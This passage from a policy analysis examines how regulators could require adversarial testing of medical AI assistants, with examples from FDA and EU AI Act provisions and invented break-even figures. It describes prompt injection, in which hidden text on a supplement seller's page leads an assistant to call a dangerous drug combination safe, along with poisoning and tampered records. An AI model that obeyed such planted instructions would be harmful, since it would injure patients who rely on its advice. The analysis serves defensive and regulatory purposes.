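A pregnant woman whose chatbot recommends thalidomide would still need a doctor to prescribe it and a pharmacist to dispense it, and either would almost certainly refuse. The drugs that make the experiments so alarming are therefore among the hardest for a misled patient to obtain. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a similar point in its comments to the FDA, urging the agency not to presume that a function is riskier because patients use it, and to consider what happens between the output and the clinical decision. A tool that gathers information for a future appointment is much less risky than one that recommends changing a dose immediately.

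This protection disappears when patients can act on the advice without a prescription. The man on a blood thinner can buy the supplement at a supermarket. Other patients can double the dose of a drug they already have, stop taking it, or stay at home with chest pain. A patient who trusted the advice would have no reason to ask a pharmacist about it.

The claim is therefore true of some answers but much weaker for others. Testers should focus on advice a patient can follow without help, even if the drug involved sounds less frightening than thalidomide.

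### The attacker's motive and access

The supplement seller's motive is money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant reads his page for 10,000 patients and his hidden instruction leads 3% of them to buy a $30 bottle. He takes in $9,000 for a few evenings' work. He also has easy access to the assistant, because anyone can publish a web page.

But he may not need a hidden instruction. He could write openly that the supplement is safe to take with blood thinners, and a model that doesn't check the claim might repeat it. If ordinary false advertising works, few sellers will bother with prompt injection. That could help explain why there appears to be no public record of a patient injured by such an attack.

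Hidden text has advantages for an advertiser. Competitors and regulators can read an open claim, but a hidden instruction reaches the model without human visitors seeing it on the page. The advertiser can also use it to tell the model to leave out a warning it found elsewhere, which an ordinary advertisement cannot do. The harm to the patient is the same either way, so testers should try both open claims and hidden instructions.

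The FDA advises device makers to rate how easily a vulnerability could be exploited rather than wait for a record of injuries. By that standard, a hostile web page is a serious threat to any assistant that searches the open web. But the rating only helps a company decide what to fix first. Comparing costs and benefits requires an estimate of how many patients will encounter an attack, which the rating doesn't provide.

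### Weaknesses that a company can reduce

Testers who attack a medical chatbot will probably find weaknesses, but it is less clear that the company can do much about them. Innolitics argues that a study done before sale covers one model version and one test population, both fixed months before launch. The company that makes the medication assistant also can't retrain the model it rents. And when developers strengthen a model, attackers can write new attacks, as CAISI did against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

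The company can still change the rest of the product. If testers show that a hostile web page can get the assistant to approve a supplement, the company can replace the assistant's open web search with a trusted drug reference. It can also check each answer against a conventional database of interactions and block any answer that calls a listed combination safe. These changes protect against attacks the testers never tried and remain in place when the model changes. They are also easier to make before launch, when no patient relies on the web search yet.

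If the best fix is known in advance, though, a regulator could require that design and skip the test. A rule against searching the open web, for example, would be easy to check and hard to evade. But it would keep the assistant from finding a drug recall announced that morning. The company would also still need to know whether the remaining protections worked. The infusion pump's designers had chosen the right protection against replayed messages, and only a test revealed that it failed after a restart.

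### Testing without a mandate

Some developers already test heavily. Anthropic publishes attack results for its models, although mostly for nonmedical tasks, and any company that gives health advice has reason to fear lawsuits and bad publicity. AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, told the FDA that existing quality rules provide "robust mechanisms" for validating designs and monitoring devices after sale, MedTech Dive reports. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed thought the FDA's powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways for these products.

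A general duty to validate software lets the company decide how hard to attack its own model, at least until a reviewer objects. The company has several incentives to test too little. Patients misled by a hidden instruction don't know it, so they don't complain or sue. Buyers can't easily tell which products have withstood skilled attackers. And if the company finds a weakness it can't fix, the record of that finding could be used against it in court.

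The evidence fits this account but doesn't prove it. Many of the biomedical models that Xian and colleagues examined had no robustness assessment, and Mindgard says it reported flaws to Doctronic, which closed the report without fixing them. Neither finding shows how much testing health companies do in general.

Companies may also test too little because they don't know how much is enough. The Consumer Technology Association, most of whose members are small businesses and startups, complained of a lack of standard methods for evaluating generative AI in health care. It opposed burdensome mandates but suggested that the FDA could standardize definitions and threshold criteria for problems including data poisoning. A published specification could therefore lead willing companies to test more without a new requirement, though it would have the least effect on companies that would rather not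 know about their products' weaknesses.

### A break-even calculation

The gain from testing over a year can be written as a product of four numbers:

harm averted = users × chance of meeting an attack × fall in attack success × harm per success

All the figures in this example are invented. The medication assistant has 100,000 users. Testing, and the changes that follow from it, cut the success rate of attacks from 40% to 10%, a fall of 0.3. One successful attack in 50 seriously injures the patient, or 0.02 injuries per success. If 1 user in 100 encounters an attack during the year, testing averts 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 6 serious injuries.

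Delaying the assistant's launch also does harm. Suppose the assistant would prevent 12 serious injuries a year by warning patients about dangerous combinations. If testing delays the launch by three months, 3 serious injuries occur that the assistant would have prevented.

| Users who meet an attack in a year | Injuries averted by testing | Injuries due to delay | Net effect of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
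| 1 in 20 | 30 | 3 | 27 fewer injuries |
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 3 | 3 fewer |
| 1 in 200 | 3 | 3 | No difference |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.3 | 3 | 2.7 more |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.03 | 3 | About 3 more |

Testing before deployment prevents as much harm as the delay causes when 1 in 200 users encounters an attack. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of users, because both harms grow in proportion to it.

In the cases below, changing one of the other inputs leaves the break-even point between 1 in 100 and 1 in 600. If a successful attack is twice as harmful, the break-even point moves to 1 in 400. If testing reduces attack success by only half as much, it moves to 1 in 100. If the fixes also make the assistant refuse more urgent questions, causing two injuries a year, it moves to 1 in 120. If the protection lasts for three years instead of one, it moves to 1 in 600.

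Testers can measure how much attack success falls, at least for the attacks they try, and pharmacists can estimate the harm from a given piece of bad advice. Both estimates might be wrong by a factor of five or ten. But the result depends mainly on the chance of meeting an attack, which could be 1 in 20 or 1 in 20,000. There is hardly any evidence for choosing between those figures, and the difference is enough to turn a large benefit into a net loss.

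Preconditions that delay launch less are also easier to justify. If the company tests while it finishes the product, so that the launch slips by only two weeks, the break-even point is about 1 in 1,300. A quick disclosure rule could therefore be worthwhile even if attacks are fairly rare, provided companies act on what they find. A pass mark that takes three months to reach would be worthwhile only if attacks were much more common.

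Researchers could measure the attack rate better than they have. Suppose each user asks 20 questions a year and the assistant reads three web pages for each, for a total of 60 pages. The break-even rate of one attack per 200 users a year then equals one per 12,000 pages read. A research team could collect the pages that assistants read for common questions about medicines and search them for hidden instructions. If a random sample of 36,000 pages contained none, the team could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below the break-even point.

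A program can easily find white text on a white background but may miss an ordinary-looking sentence tuned to fool a model. The result would also go out of date, because sellers will have more reason to attack as more patients rely on assistants.

### Small companies and unregulated chatbots

Much of the cost of testing is also the same for a large product and a small one. If the tests cost $200,000, again an invented figure, they add $2 per user for an assistant with 100,000 users and $100 per user for one with 2,000. A small company might abandon a useful product as a result. A regulator could reduce this burden by requiring only a short automated test at first and the full tests once the product reaches a certain size. A small product can harm fewer people and is a less profitable target for attackers.

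Any such threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is concerned that, under the FDA's risk grid, a small difference in how a company describes a device could greatly change the regulatory requirements it faces. Manufacturers might then design their products around the boundaries instead of the risks. The maker of the medication assistant could remove the upload feature, call the product a wellness guide and avoid the test, while patients kept asking it about their blood thinners.

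Patients who can't get the assistant will often ask a general-purpose chatbot instead, which could make delay less harmful. If the chatbot would prevent 8 of the 12 injuries that the assistant prevents in a year, a three-month delay leads to only 1 additional injury instead of 3, and the break-even point falls to 1 in 600. But the chatbot may be easier to attack, and the device rules probably don't require anyone to test it. If the assistant would have been safer than the chatbot even without testing, holding it back exposes patients to more attacks. Researchers would have to attack both finished products in the same way to find out which is safer.

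This objection is to regulating one group of products strictly and their competitors not at all. It supports extending the tests to chatbots that give similar advice at least as much as it supports dropping the tests for the assistant.

### More monitoring in exchange for less testing

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it more closely after sale. That would be a form of conditional entry. Crowell & Moring list three things the monitoring could include: periodically repeating the benchmarks and comparing the results with preset thresholds, having clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for a gradual decline in performance.

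Innolitics, which sells engineering and regulatory services to makers of such devices, strongly supports the trade. It argues that requiring evidence before sale can bankrupt a company before it earns anything, and that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. It also thinks the FDA would get more evidence overall. Covington sees no sign that the agency wants a separate standard of evidence for generative AI, so the trade would mainly change when makers must produce the evidence.

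Lenz points out that, under existing FDA guidance on high-risk and new types of device, the agency may authorize a device despite remaining questions about its effectiveness if data will be collected after sale. In practice, Lenz writes, the agency's device center has been reluctant to do so. It would have even more reason to hesitate when the remaining questions are about attacks, because a device's ineffectiveness will eventually show in its average results, while a few successful attacks may not affect the averages at all.

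Comments to the FDA suggest that the monitoring half of the trade could be hard to agree on. An earlier consultation on how AI devices perform in real use drew more than 100 comments. According to MedTech Dive, AdvaMed warned that duplicative or prescriptive monitoring requirements could undermine patient safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association wanted special monitoring only in special circumstances. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reported that industry groups advised against a new oversight framework.

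If the FDA reduced testing before sale and followed this advice, patients would get less protection at both stages. The manufacturers' association also suggested that locked models, which don't change by themselves, may not need monitoring. That is reasonable for drift caused by model updates, but not for attacks, because attackers can invent new methods while the model stays the same, and they have more time to study a model that never changes.

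The American Hospital Association asked for more monitoring in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), on behalf of nearly 5,000 member hospitals and other health care organizations. MedTech Dive reports that the association wanted requirements for manufacturers ranging from periodic revalidation to ongoing surveillance, depending on the device's risk. It also asked the FDA to add AI-specific risks to its adverse event reports. Patients wanted more transparency, and one asked for notice whenever a company updates a model.

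In its comments on the 2026 paper, the Chamber warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment or let other countries take the lead in medical AI. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety.

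Many of these groups call for "risk-based" oversight, as does the American Medical Association's *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*. But device makers use the phrase to oppose requirements that would apply to every product, while hospitals use it to ask for new requirements on the riskier ones.

### Whether monitoring can detect rare, hidden attacks

Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up relying heavily on companies to report how their devices evolve. Those reports would leave out any attack that the company didn't notice.

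Suppose the medication assistant in the invented example is at the break-even point, so 500 of its 100,000 users encounter an attack in a year. Without any fixes, 200 of them get a bad answer and 4 are seriously injured. If each user asks 20 questions a year, those 200 answers are 1 in 10,000 of the 2 million total. Clinicians who review 1,000 randomly chosen answers a month would wait ten months, on average, to see the first one. They might still miss it, because an answer that wrongly calls a supplement safe seems normal unless the reviewer looks up the interaction.

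Testers can try attacks themselves before launch instead of waiting for an attacker. If hidden instructions work 40% of the time, ten attempts have a better than 99% chance of producing at least one bad answer.

The other kinds of monitoring in the FDA's paper have similar limits. Repeating the benchmarks can show that an update has made the assistant more vulnerable to known attacks, but not that a seller has invented a new one. Tracking average performance is also a poor way to detect an attack, since 200 bad answers out of 2 million barely change the average.

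A company could look for attacks more directly by saving a copy of each page the assistant reads and scanning it for hidden text. It could also repeat some questions with one page removed to see whether the advice changes, or investigate when answers suddenly start to favor one brand. The saved conversations would contain sensitive health information, so the company would have to protect them.

Innolitics reports that the FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. Suppose such a program checks all 2 million answers, catches half of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest. Clinicians would get about 2,100 flagged answers a year, of which 100 would be bad. Reviewing those would be far more efficient than reading 12,000 random answers to find one or two bad ones. But if the program is itself a language model and reads the same web page,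 the hidden instruction could mislead it too.

Monitoring can also reveal attack methods that the testers never imagined, and the company can then block a hostile page for every user the same day. Monitoring is therefore needed alongside attack tests, though it is a poor replacement for them. Before sale, the FDA could accept more uncertainty about matters that show up in ordinary use, such as whether patients understand the assistant's wording, while still requiring companies to try the obvious attacks.

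Conditional entry could also limit the damage from attacks that get through. If the assistant had 5,000 users instead of 100,000, reviewing 1,000 answers a month would reveal a bad answer just as quickly, and only one-twentieth as many patients would be injured in the meantime. This assumes attacks are equally common at both sizes, but a seller has little reason to target an assistant with 5,000 users. A first year without incident would therefore be weak evidence that the assistant could safely serve a million.

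## Who should carry the duty

Several parties could act to prevent a supplement seller's web page from getting the medication assistant to approve a dangerous combination. A regulator could require adversarial testing from the model's developer, the manufacturer of the finished product, or the deployer (the hospital or other organization that puts the product into use). It could also assign the testing to an independent laboratory.

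Who should carry the duty depends partly on who can change the product to fix the weaknesses that testing finds, and also on who knows the clinical use well enough to tell which failures would hurt someone. If several parties could prevent the same harm, the duty should generally fall on the one that can do so at the lowest cost, which economists who study law call the least-cost avoider.

### Four candidates compared

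The model's developer has the most control over how the model treats text. It can train the model to ignore instructions in documents, and one improvement reaches every product built on that model. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 health companies rent the same model. The developer could halve the success rate of hidden instructions for $5 million, while each company could get the same result from a $50,000 filter. It would be cheaper for the developer to do it, since the filters would cost $25 million in total. But the developer doesn't know what each product reads, such as discharge letters or web pages, or which wrong answers would be dangerous there.

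The manufacturer of the finished product does know. The fifteen-person company decided to let its assistant search the web, and it can replace the search with a trusted drug reference in an afternoon. The model's developer could not produce such a quick and reliable fix, however much it retrained the model. But the company can neither inspect nor retrain the model itself.

A hospital knows its patients and controls its records, its network and the instructions it gives its staff. But it usually has even less access to the model than the manufacturer does. And if 500 hospitals each paid the $200,000 assumed earlier for a full set of tests on the same tool, they would spend $100 million to learn roughly the same thing. A short local test still makes sense, because each hospital connects the tool to different records.

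An independent tester has the least reason to go easy on the product and may be the most skilled attacker of the four. It can find weaknesses but can't repair them, because it controls no part of the system. The law can require a manufacturer to use an independent tester, but the manufacturer must remain responsible for acting on the results. The tester also needs the model developer's permission, because attacking the assistant also means attacking the rented model, which the developer's terms may forbid.

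### Attack routes and the parties that can stop them

The best party to act depends on how the attacker gets in.

| Attack route | Who can prevent it | Who can test for it | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User jailbreak | The model's developer, through training; the manufacturer, through filters and limits on what the product does | The manufacturer or an independent tester | The manufacturer, quickly but often only in part; the developer, by retraining |
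| Poisoned training data | Whoever trains or fine-tunes the model | The same party, which can inspect the data; others can only look for bad answers | The same party, by retraining; the manufacturer, by changing models |
| Injected web page | The manufacturer, by restricting sources; the developer, through training | The manufacturer or an independent tester | The manufacturer, by blocking the page or changing the search |
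| Tampered record | The hospital or clinic that keeps the record | The hospital, for access to records; the manufacturer, for hidden instructions | The hospital, by correcting the record; the manufacturer, by changing how the product reads it |
| Compromised browser | The browser's maker and the store that offers extensions; the patient, to a small extent | The manufacturer or an independent tester, by simulating the attack | The browser's maker or the store, by removing the extension |
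| Silent model update | The model's developer, by giving notice and keeping old versions | The manufacturer, by repeating its tests | The developer, by restoring the old version; the manufacturer, by changing models |

The manufacturer can test for most of these attacks and can repair several without help. It is also the only party that sees how the instructions, sources and filters fit together. These are good reasons to make it responsible for testing the finished product before sale.

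The manufacturer can't deal with poisoned training data and silent updates alone, because it depends on information that only the model's developer has. The developer therefore needs its own duties, at least to disclose how it protects its training data and to announce changes to the model. Tampered records are mainly the hospital's responsibility, because no change to the assistant can restore a drug that someone has deleted from a discharge letter. The federal HIPAA Security Rule already requires US hospitals to protect the integrity of electronic health information.

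None of the four candidates controls the patient's browser. The manufacturer could partly avoid the problem by offering an app instead of a website, since browser extensions can't alter messages inside a separate app. But it could not meet a regulatory requirement to defeat every attack from a compromised browser.

### The FDA's default

In the United States, the company that submits a device is responsible to the FDA for all of it, including software from suppliers. The infusion pump's manufacturer, for example, was responsible for the pump's wireless code. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper keeps this rule for generative AI, as Covington explains.

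Under the rule, patients and the regulator know which company to turn to when something goes wrong, and that company can't excuse itself by blaming a supplier. The rule also gives manufacturers a reason to choose suppliers carefully. But it works best when the manufacturer can keep the supplier's component from changing. A wireless chip in a finished pump stays the same until someone installs an update, whereas a developer that offers its model over the internet can change it for every customer at once.

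Such a change can affect more than the quality of the answers. Hall Render notes that the model may determine what a product refuses to discuss and how it formats its output. Suppose the assistant's model lists the drugs and supplements in each answer, and the company's software checks that list against a database of interactions. After an update, the model starts to mention supplements in the text but leaves them off the list, even though the company hasn't changed its own code. The safety check still runs, but it finds nothing wrong because the supplements aren't on the list.

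The FDA asks in the paper how manufacturers should detect and respond to such updates. One existing tool is the predetermined change control plan, a plan for future changes like the one UpDoc has. According to Mondaq, the manufacturer must carry out the changes exactly as planned. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects.

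A company that rents its model can write the protocol but can hardly write the description of changes, because it doesn't know what its supplier will change next year. Hall Render sees the same tension. The FDA could resolve it by accepting a plan that describes the type of change, such as "a new version of the same supplier's model", and lets the company adopt the new version only if it passes strict tests. That would be reasonable if the tests included new attacks as well as old ones.

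### Contracts with the model's developer

A manufacturer can use its contract with the model's supplier to gain some of the control it lacks. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate now for notice of changes and for version pinning, which is a promise to keep a fixed version of the model available. Hall Render's review list also includes audit rights, service commitments, incident response and plans in case the supplier stops providing the model.

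The length of the notice matters as much as the promise to give it. Suppose full testing takes eight weeks and the supplier gives eight weeks' notice before withdrawing a version. If the new version passes, the company can switch to it on the last day. If it fails, the company may need four weeks to change its filters and another eight to repeat the tests, for a total of 20 weeks. With only eight weeks' notice, it would have to either run an untested product or shut the assistant down for 12 weeks.

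Even with the model pinned, the supplier may change the safety filters, or pass some requests to another model, as Anthropic's filters sometimes did. A useful contract would therefore cover everything that handles a request.

Nightly tests are a good way to catch large unannounced changes, but they can miss smaller ones, so they can't replace notice from the supplier. Suppose the company reruns 300 stored attacks every night and about 3 (1%) normally succeed. If it investigates whenever 8 or more succeed, it will have a false alarm by chance about once every three months. An update that raised the success rate to 5% would trigger an investigation on the first night about 98% of the time. If the rate only doubled, to 2%, the company would miss the change on about three nights out of four. These figures assume that the attempts are independent.

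A fifteen-person company has little power to demand any of this from one of the largest AI developers. The FDA could help by expecting every submission based on a rented model to include the developer's commitment on versions and notice. A developer that wanted device makers as customers would then have to offer that commitment to all of them, and the smallest companies would benefit most. Some developers might decline to serve medical products at all.

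The company could also download a model and run it on its own servers. This would give it full control over the version, but it would have to operate and secure the model itself, and it might unknowingly download a poisoned one.

### Foundation Model Device Master Files

Contracts give information to the manufacturer, but the FDA's reviewers also need to know what is inside the product. MedTech Dive points out that both may lack this information when a device uses another company's model. The FDA has therefore suggested a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The model's developer would send the agency confidential information about the model, and with the developer's permission, device makers could refer to it in their submissions.

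The FDA already does something similar for drugs. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc (2026), a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, gives the example of a company that makes gel capsules. The company may not want to reveal its ingredients to the drug makers that buy the capsules, but the FDA needs to know them to assess the drugs.

According to Hall Render, a file could contain:

- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data
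- the uses the developer supports, and the model's known limitations and failure modes
- results on health care benchmarks, including results for different groups of patients
- safety guardrails
- commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available

The developer would prepare the file once, and reviewers could use it for every device built on that model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) stresses that the file would not authorize the model for any use. The device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

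For adversarial robustness, such files would help most with problems that manufacturers can't see. A reviewer could judge the risk of poisoning from an account of where the training data came from, and a commitment to announce updates would address silent changes. The files would help less with hostile web pages, because the outcome depends heavily on how the finished product uses the model. They would be more useful if they also gave attack success rates for each version, including for instructions hidden in documents.

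Confidentiality might also mean that the company that most needs to know about a weakness learns of it last. If a file shows that a model often follows instructions in imported letters, the reviewer can ask the assistant's maker for more tests with letters but presumably can't explain why. The FDA could ask developers to divide each file into a confidential part and a part that device makers may read, with known security weaknesses in the second.

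Developers may not want to file at all. Innolitics quotes the FDA as acknowledging that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Architecture and training data are among their most valuable secrets, and medical devices probably bring in a small share of their revenue. A promise about updates would limit their freedom to change the model. A written list of failure modes could be used in court to show that they knew about a danger.

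Model developers have another reason to be cautious, because an FDA filing that lists supported health care uses might look like evidence that they offer their models for medical purposes. The FDA could remove this worry by stating that it won't treat a file as evidence of intended use. Even a confidential file may not be completely hidden from the public, since LexBlog, discussing similar files for AI models used in drug development, warns prospective filers that some information about drug master files is public.

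Innolitics sees a commercial reason to disclose, since a developer that helps its customers through FDA review could win business from one that doesn't. That might persuade a developer trying to enter health care, but a market leader would have less reason to disclose if device makers already want its model. If the leading developers don't submit voluntary files, the FDA could still put pressure on them indirectly by asking manufacturers for more evidence on any device whose model has no file.

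### What hospitals and companies told the FDA

The FDA also asked who should monitor these devices after sale. Arnold & Porter report that the possible participants include manufacturers, clinicians, health care institutions, professional societies and standards bodies. In 2025, the Consumer Technology Association had already told the agency that there were few established protocols for deciding who should monitor generative AI in health care or how.

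Vaidya reports that the provider groups that want technology companies to carry the duty argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The American Hospital Association was among the organizations that responded to the FDA, filing its recommendations on October 19 (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). In a December 2025 letter, the association had asked for more monitoring and urged the agency to address the infrastructure and resource barriers to that work, the trade magazine 24x7 reported.

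Hospitals stand to gain from this outcome, since it would spare them work and liability. Their argument is still largely right about jailbreaks, hostile web pages and poisoned models, which a hospital can do little about. It is weaker for tampered records, and it doesn't apply to a hospital that builds its own tool, because that hospital is the maker. The term "technology companies" also covers both the model's developer and the manufacturer of the finished product, whose interests conflict. A rule that made them jointly responsible without dividing the work could leave each waiting for the other to test.

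The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's letter draws on comments from device makers, health systems and foundation model providers, so it partly reflects model developers' views. The Chamber wants the FDA's risk grid to consider whether a human reviews an output before anyone acts on it, and how qualified that reviewer is. It also wants industry and standards bodies to help develop the evaluation standards, and prefers tests of specific clinical tasks to broad claims of "competency".

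If regulators set lighter requirements for products whose outputs a clinician reviews, they would shift some of the burden back to clinicians, who would be expected to catch the product's mistakes. That expectation is reasonable for many ordinary errors, but much less so for an attack designed to escape notice, such as the low-contrast text that Clusmann and colleagues hid in medical images. A manufacturer that relies on a reviewer should have to show that reviewers notice attacked outputs, for example by including some in a trial with clinicians.

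The Chamber's preference for tests of specific tasks fits the medication assistant's specification well. Industry could also contribute useful definitions of harm. But companies shouldn't choose the attacks their own products will face, because they would know in advance what to defend against.

### The supply chain in the EU AI Act

The EU has gone further than the United States in dividing responsibility by law. For high-risk systems, the AI Act puts most duties, including resistance to attack under Article 15, on the provider, usually the company that sells the system under its own name. Article 25 covers cases in which another party becomes the provider or the provider depends on others, and Article 26 covers deployers. For medical devices, both articles have the same start date as Article 15 and depend in the same way on the reform of the device rules.

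Under Article 25, another company or a hospital becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. It also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, a hospital might tell its staff to use a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients to see first. Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the hospital could take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 15, for a system it didn't build and can't retrain.

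The original provider must then cooperate by supplying information, technical access and other help, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could therefore avoid much of the burden with a sentence in its terms of use, although the hospital would at least have been warned.

Article 25 separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies part of it to have a written agreement on the information, capabilities and technical access the provider needs in order to comply. This would legally require the contract that the medication assistant's provider can now only request. The Act exempts most free and open-source components from this duty, but not general-purpose models. It leaves the length of notice and the supply of old versions to the two companies, so the larger one may still set those terms.

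Article 53 of the EU AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models, with an exception for some open-source models, to give companies that build on them documentation on matters such as the model's capabilities, limitations and training data. This resembles a compulsory master file that the manufacturer can read. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must also document their adversarial testing, but for the authorities, not the manufacturer. The manufacturer, which has to show that its assistant resists attack, may therefore never see the attack results for the underlying model, the part it understands least.

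Article 26 requires deployers such as hospitals to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. Hospitals must also monitor how the system works, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, report serious incidents, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Those logs could help investigators trace a bad answer to a tampered letter. Where a hospital controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. That wording fits biased or incomplete data better than malicious text, so it is a weak basis for requiring hospitals to screen letters for hidden instructions.

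The European division of duties matches the attack routes fairly well. It puts the main duty on the party that assembles the product and obliges suppliers to help. Its largest gap, and the one that matters most to patients, is personal use. Someone who uses an AI system for personal, nonprofessional purposes is not a deployer, so nobody has duties under Article 26 when a woman asks a general chatbot about her chest pain. If the chatbot isn't high-risk, its developer has no duties under Article 15 either.

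### A chatbot with no device manufacturer

When the woman asks about her chest pain, there is no manufacturer between her and the model's developer. The company that trained the model also wrote the instructions, runs the search and operates the filters, so it controls every part of the chatbot. It can study health conversations on a scale no hospital could match and spread the cost of testing over a very large number of users. By all three standards, it is the right party to carry the duty, but device law probably doesn't impose one on it.

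A company in this position can hardly call health use unforeseeable, because OpenAI itself has published how many people ask ChatGPT about health. The company would have a good objection to a duty to test a general-purpose product for every professional use, including bridge design, tax law and veterinary surgery, but a duty limited to health would not require that. The duty could depend on how many people use a product for health advice, so that a small general chatbot would not need medical tests.

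The more serious objection is that the company might protect itself by refusing medical questions. If a new rule led ChatGPT to turn away 1% of the 230 million people who ask it about health and wellness each week, 2.3 million people would go without an answer, and some would need it urgently. Any duty would therefore have to count over-refusal as a failure, as the FDA proposes to do for devices.

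Legislators could cover ordinary chats as well as health modes by basing a testing duty on what a product regularly does for patients, whatever its maker calls it. They would have to define medical advice more narrowly than "anything about health", or the duty would cover recipes and exercise plans. A workable definition might cover answers that tell a particular person to take, stop or change a treatment, or that advise them whether to seek urgent care.

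### Consumer protection law

State governments have already challenged chatbot companies without deciding whether a chatbot is a medical device. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

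OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. It also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The states still have to prove their allegations, none of which depends on anyone having attacked the system.

Consumer protection law suits general chatbots because it covers what a company tells its customers and how it treats them. In a typical deception case, the government must show that a company made a claim or omission that was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that mattered to their decisions. A disclaimer that the product isn't for diagnosis would not settle such a case. If a company advertised its chatbot as safe for questions about medicines while its own tests showed that hidden instructions often manipulated it, a state could argue that the company had misled patients.

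Under deception law, a company that makes no claims about security is harder to accuse of lying about it. A company might even prefer not to test, to avoid having results that contradict its advertising. The rule against unfair practices partly fills this gap. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. An instruction hidden in a web page fits the avoidance condition particularly well, because the patient can't see it.

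The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this rule nationally, has used it against companies with poor security. In 2015, a federal appeals court confirmed in the FTC's case against the hotel company Wyndham that weak cybersecurity can be an unfair practice. The agency's settlements in such cases have often required regular assessments by an outside firm for up to 20 years. A similar settlement with a chatbot company could require independent adversarial testing without a new statute.

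That would still not be a precondition, because governments usually bring these cases after a product has reached the public, and against one company at a time. Courts also expect an order to be specific. In 2018, another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, because the order required the company to make its security reasonable without specifying what to do or stop doing. An order that only required a chatbot company to make its medical advice robust could fail for the same reason. It would be much easier to enforce if it listed the attacks to try, the access to give the testers and the results to report.
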